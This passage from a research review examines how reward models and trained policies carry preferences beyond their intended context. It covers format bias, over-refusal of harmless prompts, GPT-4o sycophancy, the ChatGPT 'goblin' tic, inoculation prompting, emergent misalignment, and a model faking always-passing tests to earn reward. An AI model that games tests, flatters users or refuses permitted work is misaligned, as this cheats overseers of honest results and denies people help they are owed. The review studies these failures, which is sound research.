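Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to reduce the unwanted preferences with new training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and left the chosen answer and the preference label unchanged. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature and fine-tuned the reward models on them, sometimes with examples from Chatbot Arena. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for disagreement.

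| Feature | Preference for the amplified version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Training reduced the preference for every feature, but disagreement fell clearly only for vagueness and jargon. The counterexamples always put the feature in the losing answer, so the simplest rule the reward model can learn from them is that the feature is always bad. That rule works well for vagueness, but for structure it makes the model less likely to choose lists when people want them, which would explain the slight rise in disagreement. With only 100 pairs per feature, though, that rise could be due to chance.

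### Bold type, emojis and links

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested preferences for more kinds of formatting. They collected answers to Chatbot Arena prompts and removed one kind of formatting from each, making 200 pairs per kind that differed only in that formatting. The table shows how often several reward models and judges preferred the version with the formatting.

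| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B, as judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX, 8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr, 7B, implicit reward | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% |

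The models differ widely in the formatting they prefer. Their preference for emojis ranges from 15% to 97%, and bold type is the only format that nearly all of them prefer. Zhang and colleagues trace some of the differences to the training data. FsfairX, for example, was trained on preferences in which exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected answers. Other researchers fine-tuned FsfairX to reduce several biases, none of them about formatting. In the resulting model, OffsetBias, the preference for bold type fell, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

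Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal result because the content is the same. The human judgments of structure in the later study by Bharadwaj and colleagues cast doubt on this, because people can reasonably find the same content easier to read as a list. Although Zhang and colleagues didn't collect human judgments of their edited pairs, they found that Chatbot Arena voters tended to favor answers with bold type, lists and exclamation marks, but not those with emojis or links. The high figures for emojis and links are therefore the most likely to reflect errors by the models. Like most of the results on length, these figures are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether a model would accept emojis in a letter of condolence.

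### Planting a format preference

Zhang and colleagues examined how much data it takes to create such a preference. They started with at most 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained the formatting they wanted to study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on the mixture and tested it on the edited pairs described above.

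| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition, about 100 planted pairs at most, raised the preference for lists by 20 points. Bold type needed more pairs, but 0.7%, or roughly 500, raised the preference for it by 30 points. Even without planted pairs, the reward model slightly preferred bold type, although no training answer contained it.

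So few pairs probably had such a large effect for two reasons. The answers in each planted pair differed only in formatting, so the reward model had nothing else to use to rank them. The rest of the data contained no examples of that formatting, so the training set had no examples of where the preference shouldn't apply, as in the earlier case where every prompt asks for an explanation. Real preference data usually includes some plain answers that beat formatted ones, which should make a preference harder to plant.

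The experiment shows that a format preference can spread from about a hundred judged pairs to unjudged prompts. It doesn't show how far the preference spreads across types of prompt, because the planted pairs and the test pairs came from the same kinds of request. An experiment that planted the preference for lists only in responses to requests for instructions, then tested the reward model on personal letters, would measure that directly.

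### When the better answer is the plainer one

Later work has tested whether a preference for formatting can outweigh differences in content. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested FsfairX, the smaller GRM and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. They split RewardBench by whether the better answer had more or less of a surface feature. FsfairX was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. It was right 90.8% of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer. Length had almost no effect on INF-ORM, which was right 96.7% of the time when the better answer was longer and 95.7% when it was shorter.

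The large model looked worse on RM-Bench, where the differences in content are subtler. INF-ORM scored 92.8% when the better answer also had the more elaborate style and 52.4% when it had the plainer one. FsfairX scored 88.4% and 49.8%, and GRM 86.7% and 45.7%. Style may matter little when one answer is obviously better but still decide the verdict when the two are close. The elaborate style isn't necessarily unwanted in these comparisons, just less important than being right, so the results show a preference that is weighted too heavily rather than one applied to the wrong kind of prompt.

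Shinoda and colleagues also tried a correction that estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts that effect. For FsfairX, it raised accuracy on the plainer answers from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered accuracy on the elaborate ones from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The correction applied equally to every prompt, as the original preference had.

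## Do preferences about refusing spread from harmful requests to harmless ones?

Refusal is a harder test of context than length or format, because the same sentence should be preferred under one prompt and rejected under another. "I can't help with that" is a good reply to someone planning a fraud but a bad one to someone packing for a holiday. Most answers give some clue to the question, but a stock refusal could follow any prompt, so a reward model can judge it only by using the prompt or the answer it is compared with.

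Harmful and harmless prompts may also look alike. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, defines over-refusal as declining "even when a safe and plausible answer is possible". In one of its examples, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter could ask for the same information in nearly the same words.

Suppose annotators judge only openly harmful requests and always prefer the refusal. At least three rules fit their choices, and they disagree about other prompts:

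| Request | Always prefer refusing | Prefer refusing if the prompt has an alarming word | Prefer refusing if the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make an illegal drug, named outright | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A recipe for banana bread | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| A recipe for Christmas Crack, a candy | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| A harmful request in innocent words | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |

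A reward model that followed the alarming-word rule would seem sensitive to context in a test that swaps prompts, because the rule depends on the prompt. But it would still prefer refusals where annotators don't. Everyday requests, such as the one for banana bread, can't reveal this error. They may not even rule out the always-refuse rule, because if neither answer is a refusal, the pair can't show annotators rejecting one.

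### Separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected preferences about ordinary and harmful requests separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a language model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, which became the rejected one in training. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The project's data became HH-RLHF, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later used to study missing combinations of prompt and objective.

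Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons scored far below chance on the other kind, so they were applying what they had learned and getting the ranking backwards. Those trained on helpfulness gave higher scores to the more harmful answers, and those trained on harmlessness gave higher scores to the less helpful ones. This spurious transfer was likely under these conditions, since neither training set showed where its preference stopped applying.

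Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned to rank both kinds of answer. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first classify the conversation and then score the answer by the standard for that class. Larger models were less affected by an unbalanced mixture. When the researchers multiplied the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

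Even so, many of the early policies trained on these rewards gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attribute this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness, since a policy can earn a high harmlessness score just by recognizing a harmful request and declining it. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range for helpfulness.

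Crowdworkers made this worse by picking the more harmful answer and continuing the conversation from it. As a result, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the objection and tries to change the user's mind. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. This didn't change the reward model, so the exaggerated replies can't have come entirely from its rankings.

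### False refusals in Llama 2

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) measured how refusals change as safety data grow. It compared six versions of the model, all trained with the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples but with different amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 samples. The average safety score rose with more safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

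False refusals rose too. When trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of prompts in the ordinary helpfulness test sets. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that the researchers chose because they looked adversarial but were safe, including the request for Christmas Crack. As the alarming-word rule predicts, the model had particular trouble with words that often appear in unsafe text, such as "bomb".

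Rare false refusals can be easy to miss in an average helpfulness score. If each one lowered a response's score by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a false refusal rate of 0.05% would lower the average by only 0.0004.

Meta used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two goals conflict. A published example shows how differently the two models can score a refusal of a harmless request. The user asks the assistant to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza "an abomination", then suggests getting a slice after work. Of six versions of the assistant, the one trained with all the safety data declined and objected to the word "abomination", while the other five played along. The helpfulness model gave the refusal 0.04 and the other replies 0.81 to 0.92. The safety model gave the refusal 0.70, more than it gave four of the other five replies. Meta selected the example to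 illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often the safety model scored such refusals this highly.

### Over-refusal without a reward model

The false-refusal rates in *Llama 2* describe a policy, and a policy can learn to refuse harmless requests without any reward model. Several papers from 2026 study models that learned to refuse from example answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses GPT-4o to remove the words that express harmful intent from harmful training prompts, which can leave ordinary phrases such as "write a step-by-step guide to". In the models' internal activations, harmless prompts that the models refused were closer to the remaining text than harmless prompts that they answered were. This is a correlation, but it suggests that fine-tuning can tie refusal to wording that has nothing to do with harm.

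*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) looks for a cause in the answers instead. It compares models fine-tuned on safety examples that contain a stock refusal sentence, the reasons for refusing, or both, then tests them on harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tracks a "refusal preference margin" before and after fine-tuning. This margin describes the policy being trained and doesn't involve annotators' preferences.

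A reward model could pick up the same associations from preference data, but a policy's refusal rate can't establish that it does. The direct test is to compare the reward model's scores for a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmless prompt.

### Reward models on prompts that only look harmful

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with prompts from XSTest, a collection designed to expose exaggerated safety behavior. It used 154 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that a model should answer even though they contain trigger words. The table restates the results as the share of prompts for which each model scored the refusal higher.

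| Reward model | Prefers refusing, harmful prompts | Prefers refusing, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 100.0% | 12.8% |
| Starling, 34B | 97.4% | 6.4% |
| Tülu 2 DPO, 70B | 85.7% | 9.6% |
| StableLM 2 Chat, 12B | 91.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen1.5 Chat, 14B | 80.5% | 58.4% |
| UltraRM, 13B | 66.2% | 5.2% |
| Zephyr Gemma, 7B | 51.3% | 7.6% |

None of these reward models has a fixed preference for refusing, which would give the same figure in both columns. Qwen, scored by its implicit reward from direct preference optimization, comes closest, and it preferred refusing even on most of the harmless prompts. ArmoRM and Starling did well on both harmful and harmless prompts, which shows that a reward model can learn much of the distinction between them.

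UltraRM, by contrast, favored compliance. On two further sets, where a refusal should score higher than dangerous or offensive text, it preferred the refusal only 18% and 21% of the time. Lambert and colleagues attribute such results to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. The choice of preference data can greatly affect these scores. Two Zephyr models that differ only in how their developers filtered the data scored 74.3% and 61.0% on the benchmark's safety section, a gap the researchers connect to the removal of refusals.

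A reward model could still do well on both sets without using the prompt. The compliant answer to a harmful prompt usually contains harmful text, so the model could score that text low and score any harmless answer above a refusal. This shortcut works in most cases, but it fails when the same text is acceptable for one user and not for another, as with the list of shoplifting methods.

The benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), tests preferences about refusing only on requests that should be refused. Each of its 450 safety items has one answer that declines and three that comply, and declining is always correct. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall, scored 96.7% on these items, which is as consistent with a general preference for refusals as with good judgment. In one item,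 the user wants to build a homemade tattoo gun and the correct answer is to refuse. Some people would disagree with that label, but a reward model that scored a compliant answer highest would lose points.

### When annotators dislike refusals

Preference data can also push a reward model toward complying. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict annotators' choices. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complex data into a small number of recurring features, on the differences between paired answers. They then used a language model to describe each feature and a regression to estimate how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

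In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers often combine preference datasets, and a mixture of these two would favor refusal in some examples and penalize it in others with similar requests. If the difference comes from who the annotators were and what they were asked to do, a reward model can't tell from the prompt which preference applies.

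Movva and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter reward model on the Arena votes. It chose the correct refusal in only 8.9% of the safety items in RewardBench 2, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the benchmark's other sections didn't change significantly.

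The low score partly reflects what Arena users preferred for toxic requests, so it is not entirely spurious transfer. The researchers read the pairs with the strongest refusal feature and found that many contained a justified refusal of a toxic request alongside an unsafe answer, and that users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness-only models are better evidence of transfer, because their crowdworkers had been asking for help with ordinary tasks.

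It's also unclear how much the corrected model's preference for refusals depends on whether the request is harmful. Reversing the labels teaches it that refusals can be the better response, but the safety items contain no harmless prompts, so a general preference for refusals would raise the score just as much. Testing the model on the harmless XSTest prompts would show whether it prefers refusals there too.

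Reward models that learn from users' reactions have a similar problem, since people may complain about a refusal whether or not it was justified. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations, uses a language model to check whether the assistant refused and whether the request was harmful. This separates justified refusals from unjustified ones before a complaint counts as evidence of a bad answer.

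### Disclaimers, lectures and referrals

A preference for caution can spread to harmless requests by changing the style of the answer, without causing a refusal. Referring someone to a therapist is appropriate if they are in crisis but patronizing if they are annoyed about a late train. The replies Bai and colleagues describe are therefore a form of spurious transfer even when the assistant goes on to help.

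In another example from *Llama 2*, a user taking part in a comedy roast asked for "hilariously spicy" insults. When trained on 1% or 10% of the safety data, the model supplied jokes and a reminder not to hurt anyone. With 25%, it opened with a refusal and a lecture on respect, then offered two milder jokes, and with 50% it offered no jokes.

| Share of safety data | Reply | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
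|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Jokes with a reminder | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Jokes with a reminder | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | Refusal, lecture and milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | Refusal and lecture | 0.94 | 0.41 |

The safety score rose sharply when the reply opened with a refusal, even though it still contained jokes. The jokes were also gentler, so the refusal sentence may not explain the whole increase. Editing only that sentence would isolate its effect. Meta presents the example as the model learning not to produce offensive content, but many people would call the request harmless, since guests at a roast expect insults.

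Anthropic reports that crowdworkers often reward evasive answers to unethical requests. To train an assistant that explains its objections instead, *Constitutional AI* (2022) largely replaced human judgments of harmlessness with those of a language model applying written principles.

The PRISM dataset, in which people discuss contentious subjects with language models, suggests that annotators often prefer answers that fall between full engagement and none. Movva and colleagues found that declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, while asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8. Answers with a neutral tone did better. A reward model can learn this preference only if its training comparisons include answers that take the middle position.

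### Contrasting prompts and partial help

The most direct remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Meta did this in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), using borderline prompts with helpful answers to teach the model to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to become comparably safe, which makes it harder to balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. These results concern policies trained on example answers. The equivalent in preference data would be two pairs that contain the same refusal. In the first, the refusal is preferred to a compliant answer to a harmful request. In the second, a helpful answer to a similar but harmless request is preferred to the refusal. Together, the pairs rule out always preferring refusals and, if both prompts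 contain the same alarming word, preferring refusals whenever that word appears. A reward model could still fit both pairs while ignoring the prompt, by scoring the refusal above the harmful answer and below the helpful one. It must use the prompt only when the compliant answer is also the same in both pairs, as in the shoplifting case, because the preference between the same two answers then reverses.

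*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a different reward for harmless prompts. It averages the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which encourages helpful answers, with GPT-5-mini's classification of whether the answer is a refusal. The developers decide when refusing is wrong by labeling prompts as harmless before training, so that decision doesn't depend on the reward model. On those prompts, this protects the policy from a reward model's general preference for refusals, but the policy still has to recognize harmless requests outside the training set.

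A reward that only detects refusals gives no credit for safe partial help. For risky prompts, Meta instructed *Llama 2* annotators to address any immediate danger, explain the risks and then add useful information where possible. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) distinguishes hard refusals, soft refusals and compliance. The paper on competing rewards evaluates answers on a five-point scale, where 2 includes answers that decline the exact request but offer a useful safe alternative, and 5 covers answers that scold the user or refuse even safe related requests.

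The instructions for the GPT-5-mini judge, which supplies part of the training reward, define refusal more simply, by direct phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". An answer that lectures the user without getting to the point could pass that check, leaving the Skywork model to penalize it.

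## Does the model trained on the reward spread a preference further?

A preference can spread at two stages. The reward model can score a feature highly in a context where people don't want it, an error that tests of length, formatting and refusal are meant to catch. The policy can also learn a behavior that was rewarded in one context and repeat it in contexts where training never rewarded it. This can happen even when every score from the reward model is correct.

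Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 to the score of a bulleted answer when the prompt asks for instructions and subtracts 0.8 when it asks for a letter of condolence. A developer uses it to train a policy, but only on requests for instructions. The policy can still become more likely to use bullets in letters, because training changes network weights that it uses for every prompt. The reward model's correct scores for letters don't prevent this, since the policy never writes a letter during training. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent it either, since the developer calculates it on the same training prompts. The formula for the best policy leaves out this effect because it gives each prompt its own distribution of answers, so letters would stay as they were.

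Best-of-N can help separate the two errors because it leaves the policy unchanged. If it selects bulleted letters over equally good plain ones, the error is in the reward model. If it selects plain letters while the trained policy writes bulleted ones, the use of bullets spread during policy training.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of the second kind comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% and its use of "gremlin" 52%, mostly in metaphors.

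The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff noticed that the words clustered in responses using "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. The published part of that prompt includes an instruction to use playful language but doesn't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

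OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. The percentage doesn't show how much higher. This part of the problem was in the reward, which favored particular words that came with the playfulness developers wanted. The company doesn't explain how it calculated the reward, which may not have come from a model trained on pairwise preferences.

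The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common in samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. This is compatible with their heavy concentration in Nerdy answers. For example, if training raised the rate from 2% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it, both rates would grow fivefold, and the words would remain 100 times as common in Nerdy answers.

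OpenAI describes a loop that could have strengthened the habit. Some of the playful answers that earned a high reward contained a creature word, so the policy produced such words more often. Developers then used some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and this made the words even more likely. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also turned out to be tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

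The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but its answers mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's did. The company instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

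Several steps in this explanation remain unproved, and OpenAI writes only that "the evidence suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so another reward could have contributed to the rise in ordinary answers. OpenAI also doesn't separate direct transfer during reinforcement learning from imitation of reused outputs, and the increase in GPT-5.5 is consistent with both. Mentions fell after the personality was retired, but removing the Nerdy answers, which contained two-thirds of the mentions, would lower the count even if no other answers changed. The reason the Nerdy reward favored creatures is also unexplained.

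### The GPT-4o rollback

A year earlier, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o after it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

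The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up records one person's initial reaction to one response. Someone in a quarrel may welcome a reply that takes their side and regret acting on it a week later, but the thumbs-up won't reflect that regret. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to a focus on short-term feedback that didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

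The evidence for this cause is weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It published no results from versions that left out one change at a time. Restoring the earlier model removed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which ones mattered.

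It is also unclear whether the preference spread in the reward or in the policy trained on it. User feedback may have produced a reward that favored agreement in every kind of conversation. Alternatively, the reward may have favored agreement only where people welcomed it, and the policy may have started agreeing in other conversations too. Testing the reward on conversations where agreement does harm would help decide between these explanations. The company's launch checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, as did trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off.

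### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

If a habit spreads because the policy learns it as a general tendency, stating the condition in the training prompt might limit the habit to that condition. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. The prompt's content mattered in another experiment, in which they trained models on insecure code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment,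 meaning harmful behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code greatly reduced this effect, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, give a simple model of why this works. It relates what a model learns with the instruction present to how its behavior changes without it:

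change without the instruction = k × change with the instruction

The factor k measures how much of the learning carries over. Suppose playfulness runs from 0 to 100 and the training answers score 90. Before training, the model scores 20 on ordinary prompts and 80 when told to be playful. Training on ordinary prompts has to add 70 points to reach 90, while training with the instruction has to add only 10. If k is 1, all 10 points carry over, and training with the instruction raises the score on ordinary prompts from 20 to only 30.

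To estimate k, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers with chosen pairs of traits, such as playful and brief, and measured eight traits with and without the instruction. k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower for large changes. On this account, the instruction leaves less to learn, because the model already shows the trait when asked, but what the model does learn still carries over. In line with this, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted trait before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the researchers could make the comparison.

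The method is also sensitive to wording. One experiment trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which the user gave a correct answer to a math problem and the assistant praised it. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced later agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. On a rebuilt version of this test, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the method rarely led models to correct the user, so a model may stop praising a wrong answer without learning to give the right one.

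### Traits that return under other prompts

Some of the effect may come from repeating the same words in every training example, whatever they mean. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* repeats and extends seven experiments using irrelevant prompts, such as a statement about the rotation of Venus. In several setups, training with these prompts also suppressed learned traits when the prompt was absent, though not in the Spanish and capitals experiment. Replacing a fixed instruction with thousands of rephrased ones often restored the wanted trait, but usually some of the unwanted one too. Most data points in these comparisons each come from a single training run.

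A trait that disappears from ordinary answers can also return under prompts that don't ask for it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models looked well behaved on standard questions but misbehaved under system prompts similar in form to the training instruction, including prompts with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues similarly found that the prompt "You write secure code" produced misaligned answers from models inoculated against the effects of insecure code. In the 2026 study, training on the model's own outputs or on examples with written reasoning lowered the rate of misbehavior but didn't bring it to zero.

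In these cases, the model learns a different condition from the one the developer intended. Dubiński and colleagues show this with training data that mixed insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, without inoculation. When the code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. Asking for the answers in a template that resembled Python code raised the rate to 22.3%. The questions had nothing to do with programming, so the format alone was enough to raise the rate.

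Replacing the instruction with an invented word doesn't reliably confine misbehavior to its intended context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a "quarantine" token to mark that context. Negating the instruction or replacing the token with ordinary synonyms often still produced misaligned behavior, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

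### A controlled version of the goblin case

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far a habit of mentioning goblins spreads. They generated answers that all mentioned goblins, fine-tuned small language models on them under one system prompt, and then counted goblin mentions under that prompt and others. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems and could earn full reward by writing its own test that always passed. The table shows how often the trained behavior appeared.

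| Behavior and method | Prompt during training | Rate with that prompt | Average rate with other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, imitation | One of three system prompts, averaged | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Goblins, imitation | "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Goblins, imitation after earlier goblin training without a system prompt | One of three system prompts, averaged | 72.8% | 68.0% |
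| Faked tests, reinforcement learning | Expert Python programmer | 49.8% | 50.0% |

The amount that carried over ranged from almost nothing to everything, so k is not a constant. Zhao and colleagues propose that models have a default persona that influences their behavior under every prompt. In their account, training under a prompt close to that default changes this shared part of the model, while training under a distinctive persona changes something more local. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviors, the behavior tended to spread less when the prompt's internal representation was further from the default's. The average correlation between this distance and how narrowly the behavior spread was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

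The third row overstates the effect of the second round of training, because the first round alone had already produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. The second round added about 22 points to that figure, whereas the same training on its own added almost nothing. Once a habit has entered ordinary answers, later training under a special prompt therefore seems to spread it more widely.

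In the reinforcement-learning experiment, the model received its reward only under the programmer prompt. It still faked tests in 53.6% of answers when a different system prompt told it not to. The test problems mentioned the same loophole as the training problems, so only the system prompt changed, whereas an ordinary conversation differs from a Nerdy one in other ways too.

### Why these results can agree with the goblins

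In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training under the opening line of the real Nerdy prompt mostly confined the goblin habit to that prompt. The average rate under other prompts was 61.9 percentage points lower. This doesn't necessarily contradict what happened in ChatGPT, because the two results use different measures. OpenAI reported a relative rise, and a habit can become many times more common in ordinary answers while remaining rare there. For example, if a model mentioned goblins in 0.1% of ordinary answers before training and 0.4% afterward, the rate would have quadrupled, even with a gap of more than 60 percentage points between prompts.

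Unlike an inoculation prompt, the Nerdy prompt also didn't directly request the behavior that the reward reinforced. "You always speak in Spanish" already makes a model answer in Spanish, so the model has little left to learn. A request for playful language rarely produces goblins by itself, and the reward kept favoring them beyond the level the prompt would produce. The model had to learn to add the extra goblins, and by the reasoning of Wichers and colleagues, what it learned could carry over to other contexts.

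Reused outputs could then have removed much of the remaining protection. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) gave most of their training examples an instruction requesting an unwanted trait and paired a small group of clean examples with varied ordinary prompts. When they replaced some of those clean answers with ones that showed the trait, the trait appeared much more often under prompts that didn't ask for it. Placing clean answers under the instruction had little effect. Goblin answers stored without the Nerdy prompt would likewise pair the trait with prompts that didn't ask for it, although the company doesn't state how it stored them.

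Inoculation worked less reliably in the reinforcement-learning experiment than in most of the imitation experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of the model under a prompt that described the loophole and permitted its use. That version still faked tests in 23% to 45% of answers under the other prompts, compared with 42% to 55% without inoculation.

### What else the policy needs

A reward that depends on context is therefore not enough to make the policy's behavior depend on context. Policy training must also include contexts where the habit is unwanted, and something must discourage the habit there. A suitable reward can do this if the policy produces the habit in those contexts often enough for low scores to reduce it. Similarly, the length penalties that developers add during policy training can only affect answers to the prompts used in that training.

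Examples can provide the contrast directly. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this in six combinations of model and trait. They took clean examples amounting to 5% of the data, repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training, and showed them under varied ordinary prompts. In all six combinations, the unwanted trait leaked less than when every example had the same inoculation prompt, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait.

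Zhao and colleagues instead added a penalty for changing the model's answers when no system prompt was present. For Qwen3-4B trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. In reinforcement learning, it reduced faked tests to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and kept most of the accuracy gain. An ordinary penalty, calculated under the training prompt, also stopped the faking but lost more than half of that gain.

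The new penalty preserves whatever the starting model does without a system prompt, including any goblins already in its ordinary answers.

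## Which training methods make a reward model depend more on the prompt?

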